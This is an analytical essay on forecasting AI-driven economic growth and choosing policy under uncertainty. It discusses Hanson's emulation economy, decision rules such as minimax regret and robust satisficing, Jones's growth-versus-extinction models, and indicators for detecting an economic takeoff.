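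Some forecasters have nevertheless bet large sums on GDP. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession can't win the bet. MacAskill's side could be right about what machines will be able to produce and still lose, if the goods that multiply become too cheap to add much to GDP.

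GDP is therefore a reasonable measure for the mild scenarios but a poor one for the extreme ones. Forecasters who expect extreme change could add physical quantities that don't depend on prices, such as electricity use, the number of robots and the time it takes to build a factory.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson's work is a good test case because he based hundreds of detailed forecasts on a single route. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he guessed that the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain without understanding the mind. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, and the millionth copy might cost thousands or less.

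He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so workers who run on computers keep getting cheaper. And as the economy grew, people would put more resources into computers, which would improve even faster.

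Hanson added that the forecast did not depend on how quickly machines became intelligent, or how quickly their intelligence grew afterwards. It was enough that they could do most important mental tasks as well as people. He also thought his conclusions about wages, interest rates and the wealth of owners hardly depended on whether the machines were slaves, free workers or debtors.

Hanson's choice of emulation as the route to superhuman AI looks poor so far. Bayesian Investor says one of the most important assumptions in *The Age of Em* is that AI not based on emulation will arrive slowly. Hanson bet on that assumption more than once. In a wager with Joshua Fox, he staked $3,000, to grow with the stock market, on emulations being the first artificial minds to control more computing power than ordinary humans do.

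He made a similar bet with the researcher Matthew Barnett, who asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, whether emulations would come before AGI built from scratch. In October 2024, 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3% chance. The site's forecast was a 1% chance that he would win another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

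Hanson argued that a mind contains a vast amount of detail adapted to the world, that the economy has adapted to human minds in turn, and that redesigning such systems from scratch usually costs more than adapting existing ones. These are serious reasons for his view, but language models acquired much of that detail by training on human writing, a route that involves neither copying a brain nor designing a mind by hand.

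Hanson has since widened his growth forecast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the next jump in growth to come from AI, perhaps as emulations "but perhaps also in more alien forms". Whether the wider forecast is justified depends on which of his predictions require an emulated human and which require only cheap labour that companies can copy.

| Hanson's prediction | What it needs | Does it carry over to trained AI? |
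|---|---|---|
| Pay falls towards the cost of running a copy | Cheap, copyable labour | Yes, for tasks that AI can do |
| Firms train a few workers intensely and copy the best | Cheap, copyable labour | Yes |
| Many copies work for a few hours and then end or retire | Cheap, copyable labour | Yes, apart from the retirement |
| The economy grows much faster | Cheap, copyable labour that covers nearly all tasks, including physical ones | Only if AI and robots become that broad |
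| Very large cities, because fast minds lose time when messages travel far | Fast minds that must react to one another | Perhaps, as large data centres |
| Careers of limited length | Minds that become less flexible as they age | No reason to expect it |
| Workers form groups, disagree and have personal identities | Human-like minds | No reason to expect it |

Caplan's criticism mostly concerns the human-like part. He argued that owners would copy the most obedient workaholics they could find and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, that most of the book doesn't depend on how "robot-like" the emulations are. Several of his examples, namely low wages, fast growth, short-lived copies and shared training, need only copyable labour, but another, the length of careers, depends on having a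 human brain.

The two men then tried to settle the matter by checking five random pages. Caplan lowered his estimate of the share that was wrong to 80%. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages because he thought Caplan had misread them or not really judged them. He counted disagreement on 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those 12 disagreements arose because Caplan pictured emulations without human personalities. If those six were not counted as disagreements, the figure would be 31%.

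The sample is tiny, and the people who scored it were the ones having the argument. It still suggests that a large part of the book would no longer hold if the workers were unlike people. As an account of an economy run by trained AI, the book is most useful on labour costs and least useful on social life.

Caplan's claim that emulations would be slaves is less convincing. He pointed to Soviet nuclear scientists, who worked well under threat of execution. Hanson answered that slavery has been rare in history, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Employers nearly always motivate creative workers in other ways. One group of scientists is weak evidence about a whole economy. But Caplan may be right about the law even if he is wrong about productivity. He offered on Econlib (2017) to bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right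 to quit its job.

The legal question would also change the statistics. If emulations count as workers, their pay is labour income, and the labour share could stay high while biological humans earned almost nothing from work. If they count as machines, the same payments go to their owners. GDP would also change, because Hanson expected an emulation economy to produce mostly what emulations need to survive, such as computers, energy and cooling. Electricity that emulations use to live on would be consumption and add to GDP if they count as people, but if they count as a company's machines it would be a business expense and not add to GDP separately.

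### Could the economy double every month?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that the emulation economy would double every month. Caplan called this his "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan seemed to accept that standard models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. He objected that zoning laws, scarce resources and any crucial task that emulations did badly would hold growth back.

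Hanson had two arguments for the figure. One extrapolates from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, which is weak evidence for any particular speed. The other starts from a 3D printer that could make about half of its own parts in three days. If the remaining half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. But such printers can't make motors or electronics, which come from supply chains whose factories take years to build.

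If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the growth formula implies that Hanson's figure of a doubling every month would require each unit of capital to produce about 42 units of output a year. A unit now produces about 0.4, so the productivity of capital would have to rise about a hundredfold, or about 20-fold if people saved everything they produced. If energy use kept pace with output, then after twelve or thirteen doublings, or about a year, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the earth, which is about 5,000 times today's energy use.

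Hanson replied that someone could have used the bottleneck argument to rule out the farming and industrial revolutions. People did overcome those obstacles, and a city or nation that cleared them first might quickly dominate the others. This is a good answer to the claim that growth can never speed up, but it doesn't support monthly doubling, because the earlier obstacles took centuries or longer to overcome. Caplan's limit is also poorly supported, since he named plausible bottlenecks but didn't show that they would keep growth below twice its present rate. The models allow a wide range of growth rates between the two men's predictions.

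### Do machines reach most tasks at once?

Hanson's forecast also depends on an assumption about the order in which tasks are automated. He compared human tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a sea that covers more of the land as it rises. If most human jobs lie on a wide plateau, the sea can rise for years with little effect and then cover nearly everything with one more small rise.

There is good reason to expect a plateau with emulations, because an emulation would have the same abilities as the person whose brain was scanned. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson criticised a television drama in which a company sells fans an emulation of a singer as a companion. He found the product sensible, but thought it crazy that emulations in that world did nothing else, since emulations cheap enough to sell as companions would be cheap enough to use for every job.

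Trained models have reached human tasks much less evenly. GPT-5, for example, has poor long-term memory. In an Epoch AI podcast, Barnett and Ege Erdil discussed why practical skills such as common sense and acting independently were still hard for AI although its reasoning had improved. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to fit a pattern where AI reaches none of them and then all of them at once.

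This evidence counts against a plateau among the tasks that AI has reached so far, but there could still be one among the tasks it hasn't reached. Many of those may require the same missing ability, such as remembering what happened at work last month, so a single advance could bring them all within reach. Nobody can tell from an overall test score how many jobs require the same missing ability.

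Without a plateau, growth can still be fast, but it is less sudden. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machines, raising the automated share from 50% to 90% lifts the limit on output 25-fold. If that takes two years, the limit rises fivefold each year, and building enough machines becomes the main constraint. If it takes twenty years, the limit rises by about 17% a year. Hanson was right that cheap, copyable labour could speed up growth whether AI develops quickly or slowly. But the pace of AI progress, and the order in which it reaches different tasks, would determine how long people had to adjust.

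## Choose a policy without knowing the route

Governments have to set taxes, benefits and safety rules before anyone knows how fast AI will take over work, or in what order. They can sometimes choose well without a prediction, as a household does when it buys fire insurance. Suppose a law tops up the pay of anyone whose earnings fall by more than a fifth. The law would cost little if wages kept rising, and if they collapsed it would cost a lot but prevent much hardship. Lawmakers could support it without agreeing on which is likelier, as long as the state could fund it if wages collapsed.

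But a robust prediction may not help much in choosing a policy. The ceiling on pay for work that machines can do holds on all four routes compared earlier, but a government can't use it alone to decide whether to tax machines, support workers or reserve some jobs for people.

### Three policies on three routes

A government preparing for the loss of jobs to AI could wait and keep its present rules. It could start a fixed programme now, with permanent income support funded by higher taxes. Or it could adopt a contingent plan, in which it passes the laws and builds the payment system now but starts paying only if jobs disappear on a large scale.

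The table scores each policy on three routes. Under slow diffusion, AI spreads gradually through ordinary jobs. Under broad automation, machines take over most kinds of work within a few years. In a research-led jump, AI companies automate their own research first, and the rest of the economy then changes suddenly. Higher scores are better, but the numbers are only illustrative.

| Policy | Slow diffusion | Broad automation | Research-led jump |
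|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed programme now | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Contingent plan | 8 | 7 | 3 |

A government that trusts its probabilities can compare policies by expected value, multiplying a policy's score on each route by the probability of that route and adding up the results. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.4.

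A government without probabilities can compare the worst scores and choose the policy whose worst score is highest. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

The government could also consider regret, which is the gap between a policy's score on a route and the best score available on that route. If the government waits and broad automation arrives, it scores 2 when it could have scored 9, so its regret is 7. Under the minimax regret rule, it chooses the policy whose largest regret across the routes is smallest.

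| Policy | Expected value | Worst score | Regret on each route | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | **7.4** | 0 | 0, 7, 5 | 7 |
| Fixed programme now | 5.1 | **4** | 6, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Contingent plan | 7.3 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | **2** |

Expected value favours waiting, maximin favours the fixed programme, and minimax regret favours the contingent plan.

The first of these results is sensitive to the assumed probabilities. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the contingent plan has the highest expected value, at 7.2 against 6.6 for waiting and 5.6 for the fixed programme. If the chance of a research-led jump stays at 10%, the contingent plan overtakes waiting once broad automation is more than about 21% likely. Nobody can estimate that likelihood precisely enough to distinguish 20% from 22%, and economists' survey estimates for rapid AI progress differ threefold.

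Maximin requires no probabilities, but it compares only the worst score of each policy. If the contingent plan scored 100 on the first two routes and its score on the third remained 3, the fixed programme would still rank higher because its worst score is 4.

Minimax regret uses more of the table, but the result can depend on an option that nobody chooses. Suppose an adviser proposes an emergency programme that is useful only in a research-led jump, with scores of 0, 2 and 13. The best available score in a jump rises from 5 to 13, so the contingent plan's regret there rises from 2 to 10 and the fixed programme's from 0 to 8. The largest regrets are now 13 for waiting, 8 for the fixed programme, and 10 for both the contingent plan and the emergency programme. Minimax regret therefore favours the fixed programme, even though its scores and the contingent plan's are unchanged, so a lobbyist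 could get that programme chosen by adding an unattractive option.

### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

Real decisions involve many more than three possible futures. Around 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. Analysts run a computer model under many assumptions and look for conditions in which a policy fails. They then revise the policy and test it again. The method usually gives the decision-maker a few trade-offs to consider rather than a single best policy.

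Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the method with a study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. The study had six steps:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many different energy users make their own decisions, which together affect the economy.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
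3. They gave each uncertain number in the model a plausible range.
4. A search program picked 1,611 combinations of these numbers to represent all the possible ones.
5. They found the five numbers that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied.
6. They searched the full range for futures that contradicted their conclusions.

They found that the combined policy can beat the tax alone if energy users have different preferences and one of two other conditions holds. Either the new technology must bring increasing returns as its use spreads, or people must learn about it by adopting it. This finding is more useful to a government than a forecast of energy use in 2050, because officials can investigate today whether the conditions hold.

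### One hundred models of the climate and the economy

Climate economists, like AI forecasters, have several respectable models that disagree. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five projections of population, income and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They calculated the best policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models.

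The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. Under that policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policy and model, peak warming reaches 5°C.

This result arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth.

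Rennels and colleagues also calculated the best policy when every model is equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the robust policy, and they conclude that averaging over models may lead to more emissions. But their own results cast some doubt on averaging as the explanation. The policy with the lowest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050, and minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model doesn't depend on the policy chosen.

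Rennels and colleagues picked the policy with the lowest average regret from their 100 candidates, but they used a computer to design the equal-probability policy without limiting it to that list. The thirty-year gap between those two policies therefore seems to come from the list of candidates, as may part of the gap for minimax regret. The choice of which policies to compare matters here much as it did with the emergency programme.

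The choice of models matters too, because even a hundred models can leave out something important. Rennels and colleagues say they could add further climate tipping points, which are largely irreversible changes such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Cai (2025) reports in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that including five interacting tipping risks raised one estimate of the harm from a tonne of emissions nearly eightfold.

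The climate result favours acting early because doing too little about emissions is much worse than doing too much. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI policy, so the result is not a general argument for acting early. In the illustrative table, waiting has a maximum regret of 7 and the fixed programme 6, so neither mistake is much worse than the other, and the contingent plan is best.

### Applying the method to AI

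Recent papers recommend similar methods for AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that under deep uncertainty, a policy based on a forecast can fail either because people cannot agree on the forecast and so do nothing, or because they trust it too much and events turn out differently. It offers robust decision making as an alternative. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the resources to act early and expand their action later, and writing rules that respond quickly to changing conditions.

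Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prioritize investments that are valuable in every scenario, such as evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. Even these investments could come too late. Sarma and colleagues also warn that many preparations may not be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI companies expect.

This advice is sensible but general. To apply it, suppose a government plans to support unemployed people with a 10% tax on wages. An analyst could test the plan in the scenarios that Korinek and colleagues constructed for 2030. Between their modest and extreme scenarios, total wages hardly change, but unemployment rises from 3.9% to 11.9%. The tax raises about the same amount of money for three times as many people, so support per unemployed person falls by two thirds.

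The analyst could then revise the policy. A 10% tax on all income would raise more in the extreme scenario, because capital income grows a lot, but support per unemployed person would still fall by more than half. The next version might let the tax rate rise with unemployment. The analyst would then look for ways that version could fail, such as owners moving their income abroad.

A full analysis would also vary how well machines can replace people, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, how fast machines can build more machines, and who owns the machines. A model that covers all the routes is hard to find. The model by Korinek and colleagues includes wages and unemployment but can't produce a growth explosion, and many of the models that can produce one include little about unemployment. An analyst who used only one of these models would miss every failure it excludes, even after running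 thousands of simulations.

### Is it enough to be good enough?

People who use robust decision making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that gives a good enough outcome across the widest range of futures instead of aiming for the best possible outcome.

The choice of policy then depends on what score counts as good enough. For each minimum score, the table shows on how many of the three routes each policy reaches it.

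| Lowest acceptable score | Wait | Fixed programme now | Contingent plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 route | 3 routes | 3 routes |
| 4 | 1 route | 3 routes | 2 routes |
| 5 | 1 route | 2 routes | 2 routes |
| 6 | 1 route | 1 route | 2 routes |

A government that requires at least 4 should choose the fixed programme, and one that requires at least 6 should choose the contingent plan. Waiting is never the best choice. This narrows the options without using any probabilities, but the government still has to decide how bad an outcome it can accept.

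Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing it to a voting system in which each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. Suppose there are ten sets, and the contingent plan has the highest expected value under six of them, while waiting has the highest under the other four. If each set votes only for the option with the highest expected value, the contingent plan wins.

Now suppose the government considers two versions of the contingent plan, one that starts payments at 8% unemployment and one that starts them at 9%. If the six votes split evenly between them, waiting wins with four votes to each version's three, although most voters still prefer either version to waiting. Approval voting avoids this by letting each voter support every acceptable policy. A voter who accepts one version will nearly always accept the other, so splitting a policy into versions hardly affects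 the result.

This defence works only if the standard for an acceptable policy is fixed in advance, for example that the poorest fifth of households must not become poorer than they are today. Users of robust decision making usually define "good enough" as low regret, which brings back the problem of the emergency programme. Lempert and two colleagues justified using regret by saying that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that adding or removing an irrelevant option should not change the result. They seem right about public decisions, since interest groups can influence which options are on the list.

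They also argue that regret can hide a catastrophe. If everyone dies on some route whatever the government does, every policy has zero regret there. This argument is weaker when the choice is among existing policies, because a route on which they all do equally badly gives no reason to prefer any of them. But it is a good reason to look for new policies, since a fixed standard would show that none of the present ones is acceptable.

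Mogensen and Thorstad's main doubt about robust satisficing is that it may depend on hidden probabilities. Counting the routes on which a policy is acceptable is much like giving each route the same probability, and the count depends on how the analyst divides the future into routes. With a minimum score of 5, the fixed programme and the contingent plan are each acceptable on two routes. If the analyst splits slow diffusion into one route with a recession and one without, and the scores stay the same, the contingent plan wins by three to two. If the analyst splits the research-led jump instead, the fixed programme wins.

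A more elaborate version counts sets of probabilities instead of routes, but it faces an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who can put weights on sets of probabilities could average them into a single set and use expected value. For example, giving equal weight to 70–20–10 and 60–30–10 produces 65–25–10.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that if the evidence is vague, the right state of mind may be vague too. No single set of probabilities would then be the correct one, so weights on the sets would not be probabilities of being correct. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and they accept that it doesn't help when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

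Experience can't settle the matter yet, because the consequences of long-term policies are decades away and existing studies mostly examine how decision-makers use these tools and what they think of them. Even if approval voting is better than voting for a single favourite, some other voting method might be better still. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this possibility as the strongest obstacle to their own defence.

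### The case for rough probabilities

The philosopher John Broome recommends a simpler approach to climate policy: making the best estimates one can and maximising expected value. The main objection is that a policy can seem best under those estimates but be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well.

Broome's approach has an important advantage, though, because rules without probabilities can give far-fetched futures as much influence as likely ones. Suppose somebody adds a fourth route, which everyone agrees has a one-in-a-thousand chance, on which waiting scores 20 and the other two policies score 0. In the original table of three policies, minimax regret now favours waiting, because its largest regret is still 7 while the other two each have a regret of 20. The expected values change by less than 0.02. An analyst could exclude the route as too unlikely, but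 that would be a judgement about its probability.

Rough probabilities may also be enough to choose a policy. In the illustrative table, the policy with the highest expected value depends mostly on the chance of slow diffusion.

| Chance of slow diffusion | Policy with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Fixed programme now |
| 33% to 60% | Contingent plan |
| 60% to 71% | Contingent plan or waiting, depending on how likely the other two routes are |
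| Above 71% | Waiting |

Two people who put the chance of slow diffusion at 35% and 59% can therefore agree on the contingent plan. Robalino and Lempert made a similar map for their climate policies, showing which was best for different probabilities of severe damage and of unusual behaviour in the economy.

This seems better than relying on one best guess or refusing to use probabilities. People can see which of their disagreements matter, and they only need to decide which range their probabilities fall in. They still have to list the routes and score each policy, and they may disagree about the scores as much as about the probabilities.

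### Growth against the risk of extinction

Disagreement about values matters especially in deciding whether to keep developing AI that could make people much richer but might also kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) studies this choice with two small models. Both use expected value, so they need a probability of extinction, but they also show how much the answer depends on the value of extra consumption.

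In the first model, consumption grows by 10% for every year that people use advanced AI, and each year also brings a small risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

(yearly risk of extinction) × (value of a year of life) < growth rate

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly 6 times yearly consumption per person, which is about $40,000. With 10% growth, people should therefore accept a yearly risk of up to 10%/6, or about 1.7%. They should stop at once if the risk is 2% a year, but if it is 1%, they should continue until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

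How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
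|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The optimal policy in the model is to accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for great wealth if γ is 1, but to stop after less than five years if γ is 2.

This model makes AI look too attractive, because consumption never grows again once people stop using AI. Jones's second model allows ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI. Using AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start, followed by either growth of 10% a year or immediate infinite consumption. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking if AI leaves the death rate at 1% a year, and if AI halves that rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

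| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1% because extra consumption can add little to the value of life. In the model's units, life today has a value of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If the alternative were no growth at all, people should accept a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much the same benefit. After discounting the future, it provides half of that benefit, which reduces the acceptable risk to about 7%.

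Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose their value as people get richer. Jones thinks AI that could raise growth to 10% would surely also reduce mortality. That is plausible, but the size of the reduction is a guess, and when γ is 2 or 3, it affects the answer much more than whether AI brings 10% growth or infinite consumption.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones gives the future more weight in the infinite-consumption case with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure is so high partly because Jones assumes a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. Jones also considers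 a world with a fixed number of births each year, where doubling the length of life would justify a risk of up to 50%.

In the models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to continue human history, and Jones acknowledges that this could lower the acceptable risk.

He also points out that richer and poorer people would choose differently. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. But these figures depend on everyone's consumption growing at the same rate. If most of the new income goes to the owners of machines and wages stay flat, a worker without capital would face the same risk of extinction for almost no gain. That worker should oppose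 the gamble even if it looks attractive on average.

Jones's model leaves out spending on AI safety and the possibility of delaying AI until it is less dangerous. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause. Its original calculations contained an error. According to an August 2025 correction, the new ones show that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

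## Decide when to act and what evidence to watch

A contingent plan needs a trigger, an observable event chosen in advance that sets off a planned policy change. Waiting for the trigger saves money if the danger never comes. It fails if the trigger happens too late for anyone to respond, or doesn't happen before the harm is done.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives by a harmful route, which would cost society 100. Acting costs the government 20 and prevents the harm. If the government never acts, it loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average.

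A government that waits pays nothing if the route turns out to be harmless. If the route is harmful, a warning comes in time with probability q, and the government then pays 20. Otherwise it loses 100. The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × [20q + 100(1 − q)] = 30 − 24q

Waiting is cheaper than acting now if q is greater than 10/24, or 5/12, which is about 42%.

This calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that acting later costs no more than acting now. If a harmless route also set off the alarm one time in five, the government would sometimes spend 20 unnecessarily, and q would have to exceed 53%. If there were no false alarms but acting later, in a hurry, cost 40 instead of 20, q would have to exceed 56%.

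People also disagree about the figures of 20 and 100. Sarma and colleagues describe the harms of acting too late as vivid and easy to blame on someone, as when a company releases a dangerous system without safeguards. The harms of acting too early are harder to see. Rules may discourage research, make open-source development harder and favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued as a result.

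Sarma and colleagues add that the fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution if pushed far enough. In the example, precaution has a limit, because acting now is worse than never acting if its true cost is more than 30. A government that counts only the visible half of the cost could easily miss that limit.

### The chance of a warning depends on the route

If AI spreads slowly through ordinary jobs, a government will probably see warning signs, such as firms hiring fewer bookkeepers, pay falling behind in some occupations, and productivity rising in the industries that use AI most. It may have years to respond. If q is 0.9, waiting costs 8.4 on average, less than half the cost of acting now.

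Trammell and Korinek note that if AI companies automate their own research first, there may be hardly any warning in wages or productivity. If q is 0.1, the loss from waiting is 27.6, almost as bad as never acting.

A government that doesn't know which route it is on has to combine the two cases. With these invented values of q, waiting is the better choice if less than about 60% of the danger comes from the research-led route.

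The government can also try to raise q. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to record how many experiments their AI agents run, how much of the code the agents write and how often they make mistakes, in a standard format that regulators could later use. A company may not want to do this alone, because the records could help its rivals or attract regulation. But if the records raised q from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 27.6 to 15.6. Without them, the government's best option is to act now at a cost of 20, so it should be willing to pay up to 4.4 for them.

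Being ready to respond quickly has a similar effect. A one-year warning is too short for a government that needs three years to pass a law and build a payment system.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known attempt to find a warning in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he asked whether computing and AI would soon reach a point where economic growth accelerates sharply. He thought the answer depended mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

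The version Nordhaus published in 2021 has six tests. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly, uses three of the tests and explains why it leaves out the others.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Does the Stanford tracker use it? |
|---|---|
| Capital and labour become gross substitutes | No: hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
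| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | No: the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Yes |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | No: hard to measure, by definition |

The fourth test shows how hard it is to choose a reliable indicator. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise as machines multiplied. But in models where machines build machines, fast growth requires each machine to produce much more than it does today, which would lower the ratio. The Stanford researchers expect the ratio to rise at first and fall later, so they would learn little from either movement.

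Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He found that capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not rising, and information technology's share of the capital stock was not rising rapidly. Trammell and Korinek report that these conclusions still held in an unpublished 2025 update.

A forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, takes the original results to mean that there will be no singularity before 2100. The tests can't support such a distant date. They extrapolate from gradual trends, so they provide little evidence about a sudden jump led by research.

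The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. For each one, the researchers use data up to 2019 to calculate a range of values that would be unsurprising today. A value in the top 5% of the range counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. In June 2026, seven indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

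The two strong results are less dramatic than they sound, because capital's share of income and the share of private business assets made up of software and research have both been rising for a long time. The researchers centre each range on the 2010 level because they want persistent trends to count as evidence, so an indicator can score as strong after many years of slow change. Even if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about two of the 12 would on average give mild evidence by chance, and often another would give strong evidence.

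One of the neutral indicators is a more direct test of whether machines are starting to build machines. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier along the way. At 100%, no one in the supply chain would earn a wage, and machines would be building machines without workers. The share is flat or falling slightly, which is good evidence that automated production had not begun to take off by mid-2026.

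### Four indicators that may move earlier

National accounts record what has already happened across the whole economy. Four narrower measures could change sooner, but each covers only part of the problem.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on firms adopting AI. METR measures it by how long a skilled person needs for a task that the AI completes in half of its attempts. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that this length doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026 the best result was at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

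METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the indicator has reached the limit of what it can reliably measure just when its results matter most. It can also make AI look more useful than it is, because a firm can't leave its accounts to a system that gets them right half the time unless checking them is much quicker than doing them.

The share of AI research that AI carries out is the most direct indicator of a research-led jump. But AI companies report the figures themselves, and a company may have reason to overstate its figure if it is raising money, or to understate it if it fears regulation. Anthropic's 80% for code written by Claude also covers only part of research. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 people still directed research strategy and came up with the new hypotheses.

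Adoption by firms is a better guide to slow diffusion. Korinek and colleagues rely on a figure of about 18% of American firms using AI in late 2025, but this counts a firm that tried a chatbot once the same as one that automated a department. They estimate that people used AI for only about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend watching how deeply firms use AI after their first trials. Low adoption is not evidence against a research-led jump, which needs only a handful of firms.

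Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, could show that AI is spreading before total unemployment does. A firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners, which is easier than dismissing experienced staff. However, firms also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or when they hired too many people in the previous boom. A fall in young programmers' employment therefore means little without a comparison with older programmers and with young people in less exposed jobs, such as nursing. Even a clear result would show only that AI was replacing beginners, and experienced workers might be gaining from it.

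These measures are most useful together. If AI can complete longer tasks and does more of the research while adoption and employment barely change, the research-led route becomes more likely. If adoption and employment change first, slow diffusion becomes more likely. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because an economy can be on both routes at once.

### Which policy should respond to which evidence

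Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are valuable in every scenario from policies that make sense only on one timetable, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI will arrive soon, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it won't.

They also argue that different policies should respond to different kinds of evidence.

| Policy | What it should respond to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
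| Security and safety rules | A dangerous ability, as soon as a model has it | Officials need access to models before release |
| Support for research, skills and infrastructure | Nothing in particular; it should continue steadily | It costs money on every route |
| Help for workers | Job losses, lower pay or shifts in productivity | Sudden losses could overwhelm it |

A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if no firm has bought it. Unemployment benefits can wait until people lose their jobs, if the money and administration are ready by then. Sarma and colleagues expect those preparations to take years. They also think retraining might not help if AI quickly took over a wide range of office work, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

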